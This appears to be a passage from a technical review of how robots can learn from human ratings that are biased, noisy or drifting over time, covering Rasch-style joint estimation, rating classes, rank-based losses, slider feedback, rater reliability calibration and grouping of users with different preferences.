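Like Lena and Hugo, examiners need shared performances, because estimates for two groups with no examinees or examiners in common can end up on different scales. Uto and Aramaki connect such groups by training a program on the essays and estimated abilities in one group, then using it to predict abilities in the other. They report that this is about as accurate as connecting the groups through a few shared examinees. For robots, a program that predicts quality from video might do the same, but any bias in its predictions would carry over into the comparison between groups.

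### Adding a term for drift

Most of these models treat a rater's habits as fixed. *Subjective and Objective Quality Assessment of Rendered Human Avatar Videos* (2024), which applies joint estimation to videos in virtual reality, explicitly assumes that each person's bias and inconsistency stay constant. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) notes that existing models often ignore the order in which people give their ratings.

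*A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* (Uto, 2022) estimates a separate severity for each rater in each period, such as a day. The model assumes that a rater's severity today is probably close to yesterday's, and it estimates how much each rater tends to change. A sudden jump based on a few ratings therefore changes the severity estimate less than one that many ratings support.

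Uto tested this on simulated examinations with five or ten raters and three or five periods. When every rater scored every examinee, linking the periods reduced the typical error in the severity estimates from 0.244 to 0.165, on a scale where examinees' abilities have a standard deviation of 1. With only two raters per examinee, the error fell from 0.401 to 0.277. However, Uto used the same model to generate the scores and to analyse them, which gives the model an advantage it may not have with real people.

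For a robot, the simplest equivalent adds a term to the video model:

rating = quality of the clip + offset of the rater + drift in this period + random error

The drift term can be estimated by having a teacher rate the same reference clips more than once. Suppose Lena rates 20 clips at the start of a session and again at the end, and gives each one a point more the second time. The obvious correction is to subtract one point from her late ratings of the robot.

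But Lena's measured drift of one point is partly noise. With 20 reference clips and the average squared change of 4.68 estimated earlier from the button study, its standard error is √(4.68 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.48. If raters typically drift by about a point in either direction, the best estimate of her drift is 1 × 1 ÷ (1 + 0.48²) ≈ 0.81 points, so subtracting the full point would overcorrect slightly. With only five clips, the estimate would fall to about 0.52. Uto's link between periods similarly pulls uncertain changes towards zero.

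A program should not always subtract the drift, even if it can estimate it perfectly. Ratings can fall because the robot's policy has improved, and COACH needs that fall.

### Whether this would work for robot teaching

None of the robot studies discussed here uses joint estimation or a Rasch model, although other studies may. A closer application is *Rating the Raters* (2026), which uses a many-facet Rasch model in evaluating large language models. Its model includes a severity term for each rater who judges how hateful a comment is.

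The button study's existing data are suitable for fitting a model with one quality value per clip and one offset, noise level and drift per rater. The study's 45 scalar raters gave 9,000 ratings of the same 100 clips, and the model would have only 235 values to estimate. Researchers could train robots on the corrected ratings and compare the results with STEADY's.

Joint estimation is riskier when people want different things, because it assumes that each clip has a single level of quality. If eight people rate a card game by how many cards are correct and two rate it by how many rules are met, the method will treat those two people as inconsistent and give their ratings little weight, however carefully they rate. The video model can also treat someone who uses only half the scale as noisy, because it has no term for how widely each person's ratings are spread.

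A household robot with one owner has no one else's ratings to compare with the owner's. If the owner chose a clip that was just good enough, the robot could subtract that clip's rating instead of 5.

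## Learning methods that tolerate imperfect ratings

Another approach is to leave the ratings unchanged and use a learning program that relies less on their exact values. If the program uses only the order of the ratings, treating a clip rated 8 as better than a clip rated 5, it doesn't matter whether the rater's neutral score is 5 or 7. Most methods of this kind use the ratings to train a *reward model*, which predicts a reward for each action in each state. The robot then practises until it collects as much predicted reward as it can.

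### Ratings as ordered classes

*Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024) treats a rating as a class, such as "bad", "neutral" or "good", and the program learns how much reward each class stands for. The method adds up the reward model's predicted rewards over each clip, rescales the totals so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, and then divides that range into classes.

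It places the boundaries so that each class contains as many clips as the rater assigned to it. Suppose Sana rates ten clips whose predicted totals, in ascending order, are 0, 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. She calls five clips bad, three neutral and two good. The first boundary is halfway between the fifth and sixth totals, at 0.35, and the second is halfway between the eighth and ninth, at 0.7. A more lenient rater who called two clips bad, three neutral and five good would get boundaries of 0.125 and 0.35. Leniency moves the boundaries without necessarily changing the predicted rewards.

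The program then calculates how likely the rater is to choose each class:

probability of a class = e^(−k × (total − lower boundary) × (total − upper boundary)) ÷ sum of the same expression over all classes

The setting k expresses how consistent the rater is assumed to be. The loss for a clip, which training tries to reduce, is the negative logarithm of the probability of the class that the person actually chose. For a clip with a total of 0.5, Sana's boundaries and a k of 30 give:

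| Class | Range | Exponent | Probability | Loss if Sana chose this class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0 to 0.35 | −2.25 | 4% | 3.2 |
| Neutral | 0.35 to 0.7 | +0.9 | 94% | 0.06 |
| Good | 0.7 to 1 | −3.0 | 2% | 4.0 |

If Sana called the clip neutral, training hardly changes the reward model, but if she called it bad, training lowers the clip's predicted total. A smaller k allows for noise by reducing the penalty for an unexpected rating. The method also absorbs a constant bias if each rater has a separate set of boundaries. It does not handle drift, because the boundaries stay the same for the whole set of ratings. If Sana becomes more lenient halfway through, she may call a mediocre move bad early on and neutral later, and the model can only fit a compromise between the two ratings. White and colleagues leave inconsistency over time to future work.

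When all clips are equally long, the classes also leave the overall level of the predicted rewards undetermined, because adding the same amount to every reward raises every total equally and the rescaling removes the difference. That level matters in a task that ends when the robot succeeds, because positive rewards for ordinary steps can encourage the robot to delay finishing.

One of the researchers trained a simulated running robot using two to eight classes to find out how many work best. Three to seven classes worked better than two or eight, but the evidence is thin because it comes from one expert rater and three runs for each number of classes. With simulated raters, more classes helped a two-legged walker but hurt a four-legged one, possibly because these raters divided the reward range into equal steps.

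White and colleagues also recruited 20 people who were unfamiliar with the simulated robots. Each person spent 30 minutes rating clips of one or two seconds and 30 minutes choosing the better of two clips, in random order. Seven trained a running robot, seven a swimming robot, and six taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip. For running and swimming, robots trained on ratings did about as well as those trained on choices, or better. People found rating less demanding but liked the two methods equally.

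People gave about 14.0 ratings per minute, compared with 8.7 choices. But each choice covers two clips, so they judged more clips per minute by choosing (about 17.4) than by rating (about 14.0).

This study used only two rating classes, so it compares binary feedback with choices and does not show whether non-experts teach better with three to seven classes. The advantage of ratings became clearer when the researchers kept only the three most successful participants for running and for swimming, but selecting people by their results can exaggerate a difference.

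### Learning from ranks

R4, the method in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, needs no boundaries. It picks one clip from each class that the rater used, ranks these clips by their predicted totals and compares the ranks with the classes:

loss = average of (predicted rank − rating class)²

Suppose three clips belong to classes 1, 2 and 0, but the reward model ranks them 0, 2 and 1. The loss is (1 + 0 + 1) ÷ 3 = 0.67, and it would be zero if the order were right. Ordinary ranks are whole numbers, so a slight change in the predicted rewards usually doesn't change them. R4 therefore uses smoothed ranks, which shift a little whenever a clip's total predicted reward changes.

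R4 also lets clips in the same class have different totals. The formula with boundaries gives the highest probability to a total in the middle of the class, which pulls the totals of two "good" clips together even if one clip is much better. R4 only requires both to rank above the "neutral" clips.

Because only the order matters, the eight people who tested R4 could choose their own number of classes, and they used between 4 and 12. Someone who had already given the lowest rating and then saw a worse clip could go lower, for example to −1, so nobody had to guess in advance how badly the robot might fail. Participants could also skip clips and practise for as long as they liked.

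The researchers trained robots on 100 ratings per person and scored them with the programmed reward:

| Task | People | R4 | Classes with boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm reaching for a target | 7 | −27.7 | −44.6 |
| One-legged robot hopping forward | 6 | 1,410 | 724 |

Higher scores are better in both tasks, and both differences were statistically significant. But seven of the eight people listed machine learning, AI or another area of computing as their expertise, so this was not a test with non-experts. The reaching robots also scored much worse after learning from the ratings than the recorded attempts that people had rated, which averaged −13.3. Part of the gap may be due to the instructions, which asked people to favour slow, controlled movements.

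R4 tolerates noise because it fits the average rating that a clip would receive. It can recover the right order if better clips get higher ratings on average, however often single ratings are wrong. In a simulated test with a balancing pendulum, the researchers changed up to 80% of the ratings to a neighbouring class, up or down with equal probability. With 80% altered, a clip from class 1 still has an average rating of 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1. R4 did about as well at this noise level as the method with boundaries did with 10% of the ratings altered.

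A constant offset does not affect the order either, but drift can.

Rarely used classes are another weak point. Some participants put only one clip in a class. R4 draws one clip from every class each time, so that clip appears in every draw, while a clip from a class of 30 appears in about one draw in 30. If the lone clip was rated by mistake, that error has far more influence than any other. The mathematical analysis of noise ignores the randomness of these draws.

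### Turning scores into comparisons

*Adaptive Learning from Scores*, the 2023 method for which people scored whole attempts at pressing a simulated button, converts the scores into comparisons. An attempt that scored 8 beats every attempt that scored less. Twenty scored attempts form 20 × 19 ÷ 2 = 190 pairs, whereas asking someone 20 times which of two attempts is better gives 20 comparisons. A scale from 0 to 10 has only 11 numbers, so at least 9 of the 190 pairs must tie, leaving at most 181 with a winner.

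The 190 pairs still come from only 20 judgements. Each score belongs to 19 pairs, so one mistake can affect all 19. If an attempt that should be tenth from the bottom gets the top score by mistake, it is wrongly ranked above ten better attempts. Smaller errors also carry across pairs. If the noise in each score is independent and has the same variance, the errors in two score differences that share an attempt have a correlation of 0.5 or −0.5, depending on the order of subtraction. A program that treats all 190 comparisons as independent will therefore underestimate the uncertainty in its results.

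To limit the harm from unstable scores, the method softens the comparisons. A reward model usually converts the gap between two predicted totals into a probability that the first attempt is better:

probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−gap))

If the training target is 1, the program can always reduce the loss by widening the gap, so even one wrong comparison keeps pushing the gap wider. A softer target stops this at a finite gap. The method uses softer targets when the two scores are closer, because a small difference is more likely to reverse than a large one. For example, a 9 against a 2 might get a target of 0.95, which the model meets at a gap of 2.9, while a 6 against a 5 might get 0.6, which it meets at a gap of 0.4. This suits the one-point changes that were most common in the button study.

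Comparing scores from the same person cancels a constant offset, but not drift. Suppose a person rates 20 attempts and becomes one point more lenient after the tenth. Of the 190 possible pairs, 100 compare an early attempt with a late one, and in each of these the drift adds a point to the late attempt's score. The other 90 pairs are unaffected. Ji and Chen reduce this problem by comparing only behaviours from within a short stretch of time, but the robot then gets less direct evidence of whether it has improved since the start.

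### Saying how much better

The method in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* asks people to compare two robot paths by moving a slider. One end means a strong preference for path P, the other end a strong preference for path Q, and the middle means no preference. Despite its name, scale feedback is therefore different from scalar feedback, which rates one clip at a time. Without noise, the model is:

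slider position = (reward of P − reward of Q) ÷ (α × largest possible difference in reward)

Values beyond 1 or −1 are set to the nearest end of the slider. The parameter α describes how readily a person uses the ends. If the largest possible difference is 10 and P is better by 3.5, someone with an α of 1 sets the slider to 0.35, while someone with an α of 0.5 sets it to 0.7. The robot estimates each person's α together with the rewards, so it can learn that these two positions represent the same difference.

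A slider can also carry more information than a choice. Suppose the person's reward is w × speed + (1 − w) × smoothness, and P is 0.4 faster than Q but 0.2 less smooth. The difference in reward is then 0.4w − 0.2(1 − w) = 0.6w − 0.2. If the person chooses P, the robot learns only that w is above 0.33. If the person sets the slider to 0.35, the robot learns that 0.6w − 0.2 equals 0.35 times the denominator of the fraction. If the denominator is 0.4, w must be 0.57. The robot does not know the denominator at first, so it needs several answers to estimate both the denominator and w.

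Without noise, the worst-case error from sliders is provably never larger than that from choices about the same paths. Results from a driving simulation and two user studies with a real robot also favoured the slider.

The model corrects for differences in how widely people spread their answers, and its bell-shaped random error allows for noise. It has no term for drift, because α is constant. An expert must also list the features that people might care about. If the list leaves out sound and a person dislikes a sound the robot makes, the model will treat that dislike as noise.

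### Estimating how far to trust a rater

All these methods depend on an assumption about how reliable people are. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2023), studied what happens when this assumption is wrong. They use a reliability setting β:

probability of choosing A over B = e^(β × reward of A) ÷ (e^(β × reward of A) + e^(β × reward of B))

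At a β of 0, people choose at random. As β grows, they choose the better option more and more reliably.

Overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a robot is choosing between two possible goals and asks a person to compare five pairs of clips. In each pair, one clip scores one point higher than the other under the correct goal and one point lower under the wrong goal. If the person's true β is 1, they answer each comparison correctly 73% of the time, so they get at least three of the five wrong about 12% of the time. After three wrong answers and two right ones, a robot that assumes a β of 1 gives the wrong goal a 73% probability, while one that assumes a β of 5 gives it more than 99%. If the robot had assumed too low a β, it would only have been slower to commit to a goal.

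Ghosal and colleagues estimate β in a calibration phase, in which they give people a goal and ask for feedback according to it. In their experiments, real or simulated people gave feedback five times for each of four goals. They calibrated β separately for demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops, since some kinds of feedback are harder to give than others. Fitting β improved learning in simulations and in a user study, even when the errors were systematic.

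They did not test numeric ratings, but a household robot could calibrate in a similar way by asking its owner to rate some clips as if only smoothness mattered, then checking how closely the ratings followed smoothness. However, a single number for reliability doesn't show what kind of error the owner makes. If the owner is lenient, the robot becomes more cautious about the ratings but doesn't correct for the leniency. Calibrating only once, at the start, is also risky because the robot will overestimate people's reliability if they get tired and rate less reliably.

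*Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback* (Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, 2020) estimates corrections to feedback while the robot learns. The robot also receives programmed rewards and can check the feedback against them. This could reveal, for example, that someone has mixed up the buttons. If 80% of a person's labels are wrong, reversing them makes 80% right. The method was tested in simulations and demonstrated on a physical robot. It is of little use to a robot that has only its owner's ratings.

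### Grouping people who want similar things

None of these corrections helps when raters want different things. Learning separately from each person avoids mixing their goals but leaves few ratings for each reward model. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues seek a compromise with PREC, a method that groups people and trains one reward model for each group.

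PREC first learns how the robot moves, using everyone's clips but none of their labels, so wrong labels cannot affect this stage. It then alternates between assigning each person to the group whose reward model best predicts their "good" and "bad" labels and retraining each group's model, mainly on its members' labels. Labels from people outside the group keep a small influence, which stops the model for a group of two or three from fitting its members' mistakes too closely.

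Small differences in prediction add up quickly. If one group's model typically gives a person's labels a probability of 0.8 and another's gives them 0.7, then over 50 labels the first model gives the full set a probability about 800 times higher, since (0.8 ÷ 0.7)^50 ≈ 800. PREC might therefore separate the virtual dog study's two large groups, which rewarded steps by different rules.

Kim and colleagues tested PREC on 30 simulated users who gave 50 or 100 labels each. With five groups, PREC separated users with different preferences more cleanly than five other grouping methods. Robots trained for three or five groups also satisfied the users better than one shared robot or 30 individual ones. This advantage largely remained when the researchers altered 16% or 28% of the labels.

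All the users in the test were simulated, and they differed only in what they valued. Each called a clip good if it scored above 0.5 by their own criteria, so the test did not measure bias from leniency or severity. With real people, PREC might put a strict and a lenient owner in different groups even though they want the same behaviour. PREC also has no term for drift, and using it with ratings from 0 to 10 would require a cutoff between good and bad.

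### Testing learners on simulated raters

Simulated raters let researchers repeat an experiment thousands of times without tiring human raters. They usually convert the programmed reward for a clip into a rating, perhaps with some errors added. A learning method that tolerates these errors may still fail with people who make different ones.

| Simulated rater | Errors | Change over time |
|---|---|---|
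| White and colleagues | None; the classes divide the reward range evenly | None |
| R4, pendulum test | Ratings move one class up or down | None |
| R4, live training | None added | Fine classes at first, coarser ones later |
| Kim and colleagues | Five kinds, altering 16% or 28% of labels | None |

*Modeling Variation in Human Feedback with User Inputs* (Huang, Aronson and Short, 2024) takes a more systematic approach. It starts with a simulated teacher that responds often, immediately and without mistakes, then varies the feedback along five dimensions to make it more like a person's. In simulation, each dimension can affect how well a robot learns. The researchers also used feedback from real people to choose the settings. These distinctions matter because a learner may tolerate one kind of error but not another. R4, for example, can average out random errors, but a teacher who always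 rates one kind of poor move highly would mislead it.

Live training with R4 comes closest to including drift. For a simulated walker, the first 40 ratings use narrow classes, and later ratings use wider ones. An attempt with a programmed score of 25 belongs to class 2 at first and class 0 later. This is meant to mimic people who revise their standards as the robot improves. But R4 merges the old classes when it introduces the wider ones, so early ratings become less precise without contradicting later ones. When a real person's standards drift, the learner isn't told and has to work with contradictory ratings. None of the simulations in the table makes ratings depend on the robot's current policy, as some people's ratings appear to.

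### When reliability changes over time

Researchers outside robotics have begun to model people whose accuracy changes over time. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) studied programs that either classify an image themselves or pass it to a person. They found nine people who had labelled a well-known set of images and passed the attention checks, but whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points from the first half of the session to the second.

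The researchers created simulated experts whose accuracy changed over time as that of three real annotators had. They then trained a program that uses earlier images and whether the expert's last checked answer was right. Compared with a program that did not account for time, it raised the accuracy of the combined system by 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points. The gains were similar when the researchers replayed the annotators' actual answers, but with only 200 answers per person, the smallest gain could be due to chance.

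Most of the benefit came from learning how the expert's accuracy usually changes during a session. Withholding all information about the expert's recent answers made results at most 0.36 points worse. That information mattered more when accuracy dropped at an unexpected time. A robot could similarly learn that ratings tend to become less reliable after 20 minutes and give later ratings less weight.

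The program would be hard to apply to robot ratings for two reasons. First, it learns from images with known right answers, and a rating of a robot usually has none. Showing raters the same clips again could partly replace those answers, since a drop in a rater's agreement with their own earlier ratings suggests that they have become less reliable. Second, Mou and colleagues use "drift" for changes in accuracy, which for ratings would mostly mean changes in noise. If a consistent rater becomes two points more lenient, giving their ratings less weight would discard good information when subtracting two points might be enough.

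A program that stops consulting a tired expert cannot detect when the expert recovers, so Mou and colleagues suggest still asking occasionally. A robot could show its owner a few familiar clips after a break before deciding how much weight to give the new ratings.
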